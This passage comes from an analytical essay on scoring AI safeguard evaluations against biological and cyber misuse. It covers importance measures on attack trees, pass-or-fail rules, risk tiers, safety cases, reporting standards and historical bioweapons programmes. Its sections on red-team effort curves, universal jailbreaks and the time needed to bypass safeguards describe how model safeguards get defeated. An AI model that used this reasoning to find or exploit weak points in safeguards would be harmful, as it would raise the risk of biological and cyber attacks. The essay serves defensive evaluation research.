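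The Birnbaum and Fussell-Vesely measures can rank the same events in opposite orders. In one table in PTC's manual, one event's Birnbaum value is more than five times another's, but its Fussell-Vesely value is only a little over half as large. PTC then averages the rankings from three measures, which produces a single order but doesn't show which measure suits the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose that an attacker has to complete step A, step B, and either C or D. There are two minimal attacks, A-B-C and A-B-D. If the steps are independent and the attacker tries both C and D, the chance of success is

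$$P = p_A \, p_B \left[1 - (1 - p_C)(1 - p_D)\right]$$

The table gives invented chances of success at each step, with and without a model's help, and three ways to measure how important the step is to an unaided attacker.

| Step | Chance unaided | Chance with the model's help | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Gain in $P$ from help with this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.0075 |
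| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.009 |

Without the model, the attacker succeeds with a chance of 0.135. With help on every step, the chance is 0.479.

Birnbaum's measure for B is the difference between the attacker's chances when B is certain to succeed and when it is impossible. If B were certain, the attacker would still need A and at least one of C or D, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If B were impossible, the chance would be zero, so the measure is 0.675. The measure for C is 0.09, because the outcome depends on C only if A and B succeed and D fails, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5.

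The last column shows what Rausand calls the credible improvement potential, the gain from a realistic rather than perfect improvement to one part. Haugen and Rausand point out that the Birnbaum value of an event does not depend on the event's own probability, and that one may regard this as a weakness. It also doesn't depend on how much the model would help, which the credible improvement potential takes into account. The model barely improves on what attackers can already do at step A, so help with A adds slightly less than help with C, even though A has the higher Birnbaum value.

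Fussell-Vesely gives A and B the same score, although help with B is worth 36 times as much to this attacker. With other numbers, Fussell-Vesely and Birnbaum can rank steps in opposite orders. If C and D each had an unaided chance of only 0.1, the Birnbaum value would be 0.162 for C and 0.038 for A. Fussell-Vesely would still rank A higher, with 1 for A and 0.53 for C.

Suppose a refusal test has one prompt for each step. One model refuses the prompts about A, C and D but answers the one about B. Another refuses only the prompt about B.

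| | Refuses A, C and D | Refuses only B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's remaining chance of success | 0.405 | 0.160 |
| Share of the model's uplift prevented | 21% | 93% |
| Score by plain average | 75% | 25% |
| Score with Fussell-Vesely weights | 70% | 30% |
| Score with Birnbaum weights | 33% | 67% |
| Score weighted by gain from help | 9% | 91% |

By the plain average, one model looks three times as safe as the other, even though it leaves the attacker two and a half times as likely to succeed. Birnbaum weights put the two models in the right order. Fussell-Vesely weights, the most common measure in fault-tree analysis, hardly change the score, so a tester who used them would do a lot of extra work and still rank the models in the wrong order.

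As in the burglary example, a refusal removes only the model's help, and the attacker completes step A nine times out of ten without that help. Counting A and B equally would be right only if a refusal made a step impossible.

Researchers have applied similar reasoning to tests of hacking ability. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) assembled seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from records of past breaches. They used incident data and expert estimates of relative cost to find the stages that are hardest for attackers, then chose tests aimed at those stages. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the time, money or skill needed for steps that used to demand a lot of it, which is also the reasoning behind criticality weights.

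The work of Rodriguez and colleagues is only a partial precedent because it measured what a model can do rather than what it refuses. Their benchmark weights techniques by how often attackers use them, but a common technique may be an easy one. They also concede that putting numbers on bottlenecks is "subjective and context-dependent". Some biological assessments also base scores on attack pathways and face the same difficulty.

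### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the whole tree. If there is an alternative to B that nobody thought of, and an unaided attacker has a 50% chance of completing it, the true Birnbaum value of B is half the figure in the table. The more weight a tester puts on a supposed bottleneck, the more an overlooked way around it will distort the score.

It also assumes that a refusal returns a step to its unaided chance. A refusal achieves less if the attacker can get the same answer from another model. A real test also has many prompts for each step. If a model refuses nine of ten prompts about B, the answer to the tenth might be all the attacker needs, and then the nine refusals don't protect the step. A weighted average would still give the model credit for them.

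Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because someone with training is more likely than a novice to succeed at every step. If half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each of three steps and the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But the actual average chance of completing all three steps is 36.5%, almost three times as high, because the people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the others.

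A cybersecurity estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has an even larger gap. Multiplying the estimated chances of success for each phase of an attack gives a 0.084 chance of completing the whole chain, while evidence on how often an AI model completes the chain end to end gives 0.60. The paper leaves the cause of this sevenfold difference open. Correlation between phases might account for part of it, or the estimates for single phases might be too low.

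Misjudging each step's chance of success is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed, but less so for someone who only wants weights. In a chain of necessary steps, the ratio between two steps' Birnbaum values depends only on the ratio between their chances of success. If an analyst underestimates every step by half, the estimate for a six-step chain will be 64 times too low, but the weights will still be in the right proportion. Errors that affect some steps more than others will change the weights.

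Rausand likewise describes importance measures as giving "a coarse ranking". He suggests starting with rough estimates to find out which parts matter most, then spending most of the effort on getting good data for those parts. A tester could take the same approach to prompts. Rough numbers would be enough to show that B in the example matters more than A, because the gap between them is so wide. Much better numbers would be needed to justify ranking A above C.

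### Where fixed weights break down

Even with a perfect tree, the value of one refusal can depend on the others. In the example, an attacker with full help has a 0.479 chance of success. If the model refuses only C, this falls just to 0.456, because D remains available.

The effect is mild here because the model adds little to either C or D. Suppose the attacker's chance of completing each of these were 0.1 unaided and 0.9 with help, with A and B unchanged. With full help, the attacker's overall chance would be 0.564. Refusing C lowers it to 0.519, and refusing D as well lowers it to 0.108. So refusing D lowers the attacker's chance by about 0.05 if the model answers C, but by about 0.41 if it already refuses C. No single weight for D can be right in both cases. If the attacker can switch routes, refusing one may reduce the attacker's chance very little until the model refuses the rest.

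Necessary steps also interact. In the original example, a model that refuses A, C and D prevents 21% of the uplift, and a model that refuses only B prevents 93%. These shares add up to 114%, but the two models' scores in any weighted average must add up to 100%, because exactly one of the models refuses each prompt. No choice of weights can therefore make both scores equal the share of uplift prevented, although many choices rank the models correctly.

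The weights also depend on which attacker the analyst starts from. The Birnbaum values in the table are for someone working without the model. For someone who already has its help with every step, they are 0.504 for A, 0.798 for B, and 0.228 each for C and D. B stands out less because the model has made it easier. Weights based on these values give a score of 55% for refusing A, C and D and 45% for refusing only B, again the wrong order. A tester who looked for bottlenecks by studying people already using an unrestricted model could easily make this mistake and give too little weight to the step where refusals do the most good.

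An analyst with a complete tree could skip the weights and calculate the attacker's remaining chance of success directly. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes models of this kind for nine cyberattack scenarios. Each one multiplies the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from a successful attack, and breaks the chance of success into separate steps. This handles alternatives and interactions properly, but it requires a probability for every step, whereas weights require only relative importance. The models also split the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers, which matters for weighting too, and how often each one tries.

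### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a simple model to compare the biological threat from the many actors with few resources with the threat from the few powerful ones. In their model, an attacker must complete $N$ independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

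If $n(x)$ is the number of actors with power $x$ and $s(x)$ is their chance at each step, and the steps are equally hard, the number of successes to expect from them is

$$n(x)\, s(x)^N$$

As power increases, the first factor falls and the second rises, and a larger $N$ makes the second matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak actors with a 20% chance at each step and ten strong ones with a 90% chance. If the attack takes six steps and everyone tries once, we would expect 0.64 successes from the weak actors and 5.3 from the strong ones. With three steps, the expected numbers are 80 and 7.3. Removing three steps therefore multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by 125 and the strong actors' by only 1.4.

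Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion in general terms. In their model, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do.

The last result supports criticality weights fairly directly, but the version with equally hard steps counts against them. There, every step has the same Birnbaum value and would get the same weight, so the number of steps the model makes easier is what matters. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) draw on this lesson from Sandberg and Nelson in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, where they argue that European regulators should cover ESM3, a protein-design model. They say that making several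 steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

If a weak actor has a 20% chance of success at each of six steps, making one step certain multiplies the chance of overall success by five, while doubling the chance at three steps to 40% multiplies it by eight. A model that gives moderate help with several steps can therefore be more dangerous than one that completely solves a single step. A tester who put nearly all the weight on one supposed bottleneck would score the more dangerous model as safer.

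How strongly this counts against weighting depends on how unequal the steps are, which can't be determined from the model. Sandberg and Nelson assumed the shape of the curve and the spread of power, and did not measure how hard any step is. Their result about the hardest step holds for any long chain of independent steps, biological or not, so it is a reason to investigate whether such a step exists but weak evidence that it does.

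The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. Suppose one stage of a chain has a 4% chance of success and could equally well be described as two steps with a 20% chance each. Its Birnbaum value is $P/0.04$, or $25P$, as a single step, but only $10P$ in total as two steps worth $5P$ each. If the test has one prompt per step, splitting the stage therefore cuts its total weight by more than half. Testers who weight by criticality would have to agree on how finely to divide an attack as well as on how hard each part is.

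They would also have to agree on which attacker the weights are for. In a two-step attack, a weak actor might have a 90% chance of completing the first step and a 5% chance of completing the second, while a strong actor has a 90% chance at each. The second step then deserves 18 times the weight of the first for the weak actor, but the same weight for the strong one. Perfect help with either step would raise the strong actor's chance of success by only about a tenth.

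For a chatbot open to the public, there is a good argument for basing the weights on weaker attackers, because there are far more of them and they have the most to gain from help. The same weights could be a poor guide to the danger from a well-resourced group, which may have no trouble with the step that stops everyone else and may want a model's help with something different.

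## The case for thresholds, risk tiers and safety cases instead of a weighted average

Supporters of thresholds, risk tiers and safety cases think a weighted average is the wrong way to judge safeguards, however carefully experts choose the weights. An attacker needs only one working route, and refusals on other routes don't block it.

Suppose a test covers ten alternative routes to the same goal, weighted equally, and a model refuses everything about nine of them but answers everything about the tenth. It scores 90%. If the testers add ten more routes and the model refuses all of those too, its score rises to 95%, although an attacker can still use the tenth route just as before. Better weights don't solve this, because testers would have to put nearly all the weight on the open route for the score to reflect it, which requires knowing in advance which route that is.

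An attacker blocked by one product can also try another. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive of their 52 models answered 95% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER, and that the models together answered 97.5%. They conclude that one developer's refusals give incomplete protection however strict they are, and they want developers to adopt a common minimum. An average score can't serve as that minimum if a developer can reach it while leaving one subject unprotected.

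### Pass-or-fail rules

One replacement for an average is a worst-category score. Testers work out the refusal rate $R_k$ for each category $k$ and report only the lowest:

$$R_{\min} = \min_k R_k$$

In the earlier example of a model that refuses 99% of prompts on nine steps and 10% on a tenth, the plain average is about 90% and the worst-category score is 10%. Setting the same pass mark for every category has a similar effect to using the worst-category score, since one bad category fails the model.

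OpenAI applies this reasoning to repeated attempts. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers converse with the model and adapt as they go. They get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the attempts were independent and the model responded safely in a share $s$ of them, its chance of passing would be $s^n$. With 20 attempts, a model that responds safely 95% of the time would pass 36% of the time, and one that responds safely 99% of the time would pass 82% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but a model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still have a large chance of failing at least once against a persistent attacker.

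Anthropic used a different rule in a bug bounty for its classifiers, which it reported on in early 2025. A method counted as a universal jailbreak only if it drew detailed answers to every question on a fixed list.

Under OpenAI's rule, the safeguards fail if the model gives even one unsafe answer. This makes sense when the attempts are alternatives, as at an OR node in an attack tree. Anthropic's rule, under which the safeguards hold if even one question is blocked, makes sense when the questions cover steps that are all necessary, as at an AND node, and the attacker can't complete any of them without help.

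That last condition often fails, because attackers can manage some steps without help. In the earlier example of steps A to D, a model that refused everything except help with the bottleneck, B, prevented far less uplift than a model that refused only B. But both models answer at least one prompt and refuse at least one, so a worst-category score gives both zero and an all-questions rule passes both. To tell them apart, a tester has to know which step attackers struggle with, so pass-or-fail rules don't remove the need for the knowledge that criticality weights require.

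Worst-category scores are also noisy when each category has few prompts. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95% in each of ten categories, and a test has 20 prompts per category. The average over all 200 prompts will usually fall within about three points of 95%. But the lowest of the ten category scores will average about 87%, and will be 85% or lower more often than not. With 100 prompts per category, the lowest score would average about 91%. A model can look worse just because the testers divided the prompts more finely.

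Testing against a pass mark close to 100% also takes a lot of prompts. A model has to refuse about 300 randomly chosen prompts in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that its true refusal rate is at least 99%. BioTIER has 249 prompts in its most dangerous tier, and fewer in any single theme.

Scoring by the worst theme would create another problem for BioTIER. Most of the 52 models answered everything in the one theme mentioned earlier, so most would score zero. The score couldn't distinguish a model that refuses almost everything else from one that refuses almost nothing. Whether zero is fair depends on how much attackers rely on that theme, so this method still requires a judgment about criticality.

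### What developers and testers reported in late 2026

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives separate biology scores for severe, dual-use and benign prompts. The card also summarises a longer internal report on the safeguards. That report informed the advice OpenAI's leadership received before deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the published scores were only part of the evidence for that decision.

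OpenAI's account of how an attack might unfold weakens the argument that one open route is enough. The company says it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with several steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to make that help slow and difficult to get. If OpenAI is right, a rule that fails a model for one unsafe answer is too strict for biology, and testers should worry more about how much help an attacker can accumulate. OpenAI also says its biological threat models focus on bottlenecks that experts have identified, which may differ between kinds of attacker, but its table of refusal results doesn't divide the prompts by bottleneck.

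SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why separate results can be useful. SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout the testing.

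If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have recorded 100% and missed the problem. The problem mattered because a user might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might turn them off for a trusted customer. Averaging the early version's result with results on other tasks would have made the failure look smaller, and averaging it with the production versions' results would have hidden which layer was weak.

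Anthropic has proposed a draft framework that grades each jailbreak by severity. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and its measures include how much capability a jailbreak gives the user and over how broad a range of tasks. Anthropic later reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1. Checking for any critical jailbreak works like a pass-or-fail rule, because harmless jailbreaks can't add up to a critical one, however many there are. But someone still has to judge how much each jailbreak helps an attacker. The scale covers cybersecurity, so it would need different criteria for biology.

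A pass mark also means little unless everyone uses the same test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts and 91.1% of dual-use ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on BioTIER's high-risk prompts. The prompts and the marking differ, so both results may be correct, but with a pass mark of 90% the model would pass the first test and fail the second.

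### Risk tiers as an access policy

Risk tiers allow a separate rule for each level of severity. BioTIER's three tiers are mainly a policy on who should get an answer.

Marshall and colleagues think developers should exclude the most dangerous tier of material from training data and models should refuse to discuss it with general users. Biosecurity specialists might get access after extra vetting, but only to test what a model can still do with its safeguards in place. Verified researchers could get answers about the dual-use research in the middle tier, and anyone could get answers about the harmless tier.

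A developer can set a separate minimum score for each risk tier without deciding whether one refusal in the top tier is worth two or ten in the middle tier. Separate minimums also keep dangerous answers in the top tier from being offset by more refusals of dual-use prompts.

But tiers don't order prompts by criticality. Marshall and colleagues based them on biosecurity impact, potential for misuse and scientific necessity. They also labelled each prompt with details such as its theme, the type of organism or toxin, and how skilled the person asking appears to be. None of these labels records the stage of an attack that an answer would help with. A top-tier prompt about something most attackers can already do could therefore be less critical than a dual-use prompt about the step at which most of them fail.

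Existing safeguards are somewhat stricter on more severe prompts. Of the ten dangerous prompts that all 52 models usually refused, nine were in the top tier. Developers' published results by tier are less consistent. The table compares OpenAI's results on its own prompts with the BioTIER results in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model.

| Model | Test | Most dangerous tier | Dual-use tier | Benign prompts answered |
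|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's own | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Beam | BioTIER | 62.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% |

For the two dangerous tiers, OpenAI's figures are the share of responses it judged safe and Beam's are refusal rates, so the two developers' rows are not comparable. Within each row, OpenAI's models did better on severe prompts than on dual-use ones, while Beam refused a slightly smaller share of the most dangerous prompts than of those in the other tier. That 4.4-point gap could easily be chance, with 249 prompts in one tier and 149 in the other. But there is no sign that Beam's safeguards are stricter where BioTIER's policy requires them to be, and readers could not tell this from its combined score of 64.6%.

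Reflection AI counts every prompt equally within each part of the test. Its report opens with an average over many kinds of harm, in which Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. The biology score is 24 points lower, though part of the gap may have nothing to do with biology because the two figures come from different tests. A reader concerned about biological weapons would still learn more from the tier scores.

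A minimum for each tier only partly solves the problem with averages, because the score within a tier is still an average. The theme that most models failed to block belongs to BioTIER's top tier. The four Claude models with the best overall scores answered as many as 83% of the prompts in that theme. Yet they made so few other mistakes that all four would pass a 90% minimum for the whole tier, even if all their failures were in it. Testers could set minimums for single themes instead, but each theme has fewer prompts, so chance would have more influence on which models passed.

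### How a safety case works

In a safety case, a refusal score is only one piece of evidence in a longer argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in early 2025, describes five steps for building such an argument:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards that will be in place, including limits on who can use the system and plans for keeping the protection effective.
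3. Collect evidence that they work, such as results from fixed sets of prompts and from red teams (people who try to defeat the safeguards), with outsiders gathering or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people may discover new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the reasons so that others can review them.

A requirement at the first step might be that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out a particular kind of attack. A developer can't meet this requirement by preventing a different kind of attack unusually well. Developers who follow the five steps decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count.

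*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer that wants to show that its model, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a stated level. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

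Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They hide these requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise design them around the test.

A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil the requests. Its members can work in any order and use whatever resources a novice could obtain. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each member showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of effort. The developer separately estimates how long account bans would delay an attacker and adds that time to the curves.

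An uplift model turns this effort into an estimate of risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the expected harm from a successful one, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the expected harm per year is

$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift. To find the chance of success with safeguards, $p_{\text{post}}$, Clymer and colleagues start with the chance of success using an unprotected model, $p_{\text{pre}}$, and delay it:

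$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests fulfilled, $Q$ is the number an attacker would make each day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to bypass the safeguards for $r$ requests. An attacker who makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers would get them from an unprotected model in 20 days. If bypassing the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. Most people might give up before then, so the safeguards could prevent much of the harm even if a patient attacker would eventually get every answer.

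In the last part of the case, the developer compares the estimated risk with the threshold. It releases the model only if the risk is below the threshold, continues testing after release, and promises to correct any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to test whether a month was fast enough. With their example figures, the risk took about three months to cross the threshold. They warn that this kind of case is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, because a developer might not react in time.

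### Where criticality enters a safety case

The uplift model doesn't use step weights directly, but the developer still makes choices about criticality in several places, including the mix of requests. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the share of requests for each stage match what a real attacker would ask, which weights the stages by how often attackers ask about them. Attackers may well ask more questions about a step that gives them trouble, in which case frequency would partly track criticality. But novices might also ask many questions about routine steps, and a single answer might be enough to get them past a bottleneck.

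Counting fulfilled requests then has much the same problem as equal weights. Suppose ten of the 100 requests concern a bottleneck, and the other 90 concern steps the attacker could manage without the model. If the safeguards block the 90 but let the ten through easily, the red team's curve will show ten requests fulfilled. At five requests a day, that would count as only two days' progress in the uplift model, even though the attacker already has all the help they needed.

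The model does allow some requests to matter more than others, because $p_{\text{pre}}$ need not rise at a steady rate. If experts think that most novices get stuck at one stage, they can draw a curve that rises steeply once the unprotected AI model has helped an attacker through it. Requests made at that stage would then add more to the estimated risk. But this works only if the red team fulfils requests in the order that an attacker would make them. In the main version of the safety case, red team members can start with whichever requests are easiest.

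Clymer and colleagues describe this freedom as conservative, meaning that it should make the estimated risk too high. It does when the easy requests are routine. If the red team quickly fulfils the 90 routine requests and gets stuck on the ten about the bottleneck, the uplift model will greatly overstate the attacker's progress. But when the requests about the bottleneck are the easiest to fulfil, the estimate will be too low.

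They offer two variations that would change this. The red team could work through the requests in an attacker's likely order, which would restore the link between each request and the matching part of the curve. Or the developer could divide the requests into categories and score the red team by the category in which it fulfilled the fewest requests. This second method resembles Anthropic's all-questions rule. It assumes that an attacker needs the model's help in every category, so safeguards that blocked only routine requests would keep the red team's score at zero, however much the model helped with the bottleneck.

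### Whether the estimates are any firmer than weights

The strongest objection to safety cases is that their inputs are at least as open to dispute as step weights. Experts have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, how much harm they would do, and how likely they are to succeed with and without an unprotected model. In the example, the only evidence for several of the main claims is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

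As with the earlier estimates of attack success, some errors make a risk estimate wrong without changing how models rank. If experts underestimate the number of attempts by half, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, but the safer of two models would still have the lower estimated risk.

Trials with human participants could improve these estimates, but small ones don't improve them much. Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning a hypothetical laboratory task. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, so a success curve based on this trial would depend heavily on that participant.

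The trial also used something close to criticality weights. Experts chose 14 features that a successful plan should have and weighted each by its importance to success. These features made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far through the sequence of stages a plan got. In the same report, however, Reflection AI counted every refusal prompt equally.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that a safety case at least leads to a decision about release, which neither kind of average does, and that it states each assumption separately. A critic who thinks attackers are more patient than the developer assumed can change that assumption and recalculate the risk. Developers can also allow for uncertainty by choosing cautious values, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

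### Proposals for a common standard

Reporting standards first covered what models can do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers describe tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. It covers what the tests measure, how developers run them and how the results inform decisions.

Sudarshan and Righetti address safeguards in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which the research organisation GovAI published in June 2026. They make seven recommendations under four principles:

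| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies (1 and 2) | Report results on shared tests, by category of biological risk, along with how often safeguards block harmless prompts. Report in a standard way how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
| The deployment environment (3) | Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major version of the product, not once for the underlying model. |
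| Safeguards that change over time (4 and 5) | Specify how requirements become stricter as biological uplift increases. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates. |
| Legitimate scientific use (6 and 7) | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. Add other oversight wherever this relaxes the restrictions on a model. |

None of the seven proposals calls for criticality weights. The first comes closest, because results by category would let readers apply their own weights or look for the worst score. But categories of biological risk may not match steps in an attack, so readers might still be unable to tell how well a model's safeguards block a bottleneck step. The fourth addresses criticality only indirectly, since it would tie the strictness of the safeguards to the uplift a model could provide without specifying which refusals matter most.

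Two of the recommendations would make pass-or-fail rules and safety cases easier to use. Shared tests would give a pass mark the same meaning for every developer. Standard reports on how easily people can defeat the safeguards would supply something like the effort curves that Clymer and colleagues need.

Sudarshan and Righetti also sketch composite "safeguard levels", which would combine evidence about the model with evidence about access controls and monitoring after release. The levels would help people judge whether a product's safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker. This raises the same problem as combining prompts. If strong monitoring can make up for weak refusals, someone has to decide how much monitoring offsets a given weakness in refusals. If it can't, the weakest part sets the level, even where another safeguard would have stopped the attacker.

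## What past weapons programmes show about bottlenecks

Criticality weights, pass-or-fail rules and safety cases all depend on knowing what stops attackers who have no help. Past weapons programmes are one source of evidence. If they kept failing at the same few steps, testers could base their weights on those failures and expect the weights to stay valid.

Scholars who have studied these programmes mostly attribute failure to other causes, such as skills that nobody wrote down, teams that broke up, managers who ruled by fear, and the harm done by secrecy. These causes affect many steps at once, and few correspond to a question someone might ask a chatbot.

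### Skills that instructions leave out

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. She interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet programmes, and concludes that the greatest barrier was access to specialised knowledge. Much of this was tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey.

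Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People can put the first kind into words, but only through direct contact with the person who needs it. They cannot or do not put the second into words, because they use it unconsciously or it is too complex, and a newcomer acquires it only through long collaboration.

In a later article on AI, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she adds that teams and organisations hold some of this knowledge. A team builds up knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation has habits of working and reasoning that shape its results. Anyone repeating past work needs the individual, team and organisational knowledge, and she thinks no individual can have all of it.

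Her main example is a weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive written protocols, but its staff could not reproduce the work until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three of the transfer's five years, and the result still differed from the original.

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which reviews the book, mentions similar cases outside biological weapons. One contested influenza study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and the published article was eight pages long. In the early 2000s, the United States tried to reproduce a foam that it had once made for Trident missile warheads. Specialists had retired in the meantime, and the government ran into technical problems and rising costs.

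Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger*, examines how analysts assess bioweapons threats. Her cases include Soviet weapons work, Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories, and two experiments in synthetic genomics, the building of genetic material from scratch. According to Patel's write-up of a talk on the book, Vogel argues that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that goes with it. Experts who set safeguard weights from documents might make the same mistake and give the most weight to the steps that look hardest on paper, which are not necessarily the ones that stopped people in practice.

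### Five programmes and why they disappointed

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the outcomes to two sets of causes. Three are internal to a programme: how the work is organised, the management style, and the social setting in which people create knowledge. Five are external: foreign technical help, the ability to absorb that help, the priority leaders give the programme, its economic circumstances, and its location.

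The American programme had the backing of a rich state and ran for almost three decades. It acquired a complete capacity for research, production and testing but never made a weapon that suited military doctrine or needs. She blames divided management, poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. In her reply to the reviewers, she adds that projects stopped and started because the programme had nobody like Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project (the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb) and kept its political and financial support steady.

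The Soviet programme was larger than the American one and started 20 years earlier, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about as much. Central planners insisted on rigid procedures, officials interfered in scientific questions, and the economy could not reliably supply what the work needed. Facilities were far apart, and what one innovative site learned did not spread to the others. Staff sometimes faked their results. The Soviet Union continued the programme illegally after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and secrecy raised costs and damaged the science. Despite enormous spending over its last two decades, the programme never produced the new generation of weapons it was working towards.

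Iraq also ran a secret state programme, though a much smaller one. It started with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime wanted party loyalists and soon removed the professional scientists. Violent political interference, interruptions and a poor organisational structure weakened the programme further.

South Africa's programme was small and secret too, but its political and military leaders left it alone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that its director used this freedom for personal gain and crippled the programme's resources. She also argues that covert programmes tend to choose staff for loyalty over competence and to organise work around avoiding detection, which makes it harder for staff to learn.

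Aum Shinrikyo is the only non-state group of the five. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises a 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that study. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties and several foreign offices, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had scientific training but lacked the practical experience the work required.

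The cult also disrupted its own work. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, members expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. They did not seriously resume work on biological weapons until 1992. Bleek describes short attention spans, impatience with technical problems, and a leader whose whims set the direction. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone.

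### From five programmes to a set of weights

None of these causes is a step in an attack pathway. To get weights from them, an analyst would first have to work out how much each cause mattered, then trace its effect on each step. Five programmes are too few to work out how much each of eight causes mattered. By Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 or 20 cases per measurement, an analyst would need 120 to 160 programmes. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, praises the framework but notes that it is "inductively derived" from these same five cases. They therefore can't also serve as an independent test of it.

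The table compares two of the factors with the outcome. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as having a working weapon if the weapon could cause mass casualties.

| Programme | Treatment by those in power | Expertise | Working weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low priority, unsteady support | Ample | Yes |
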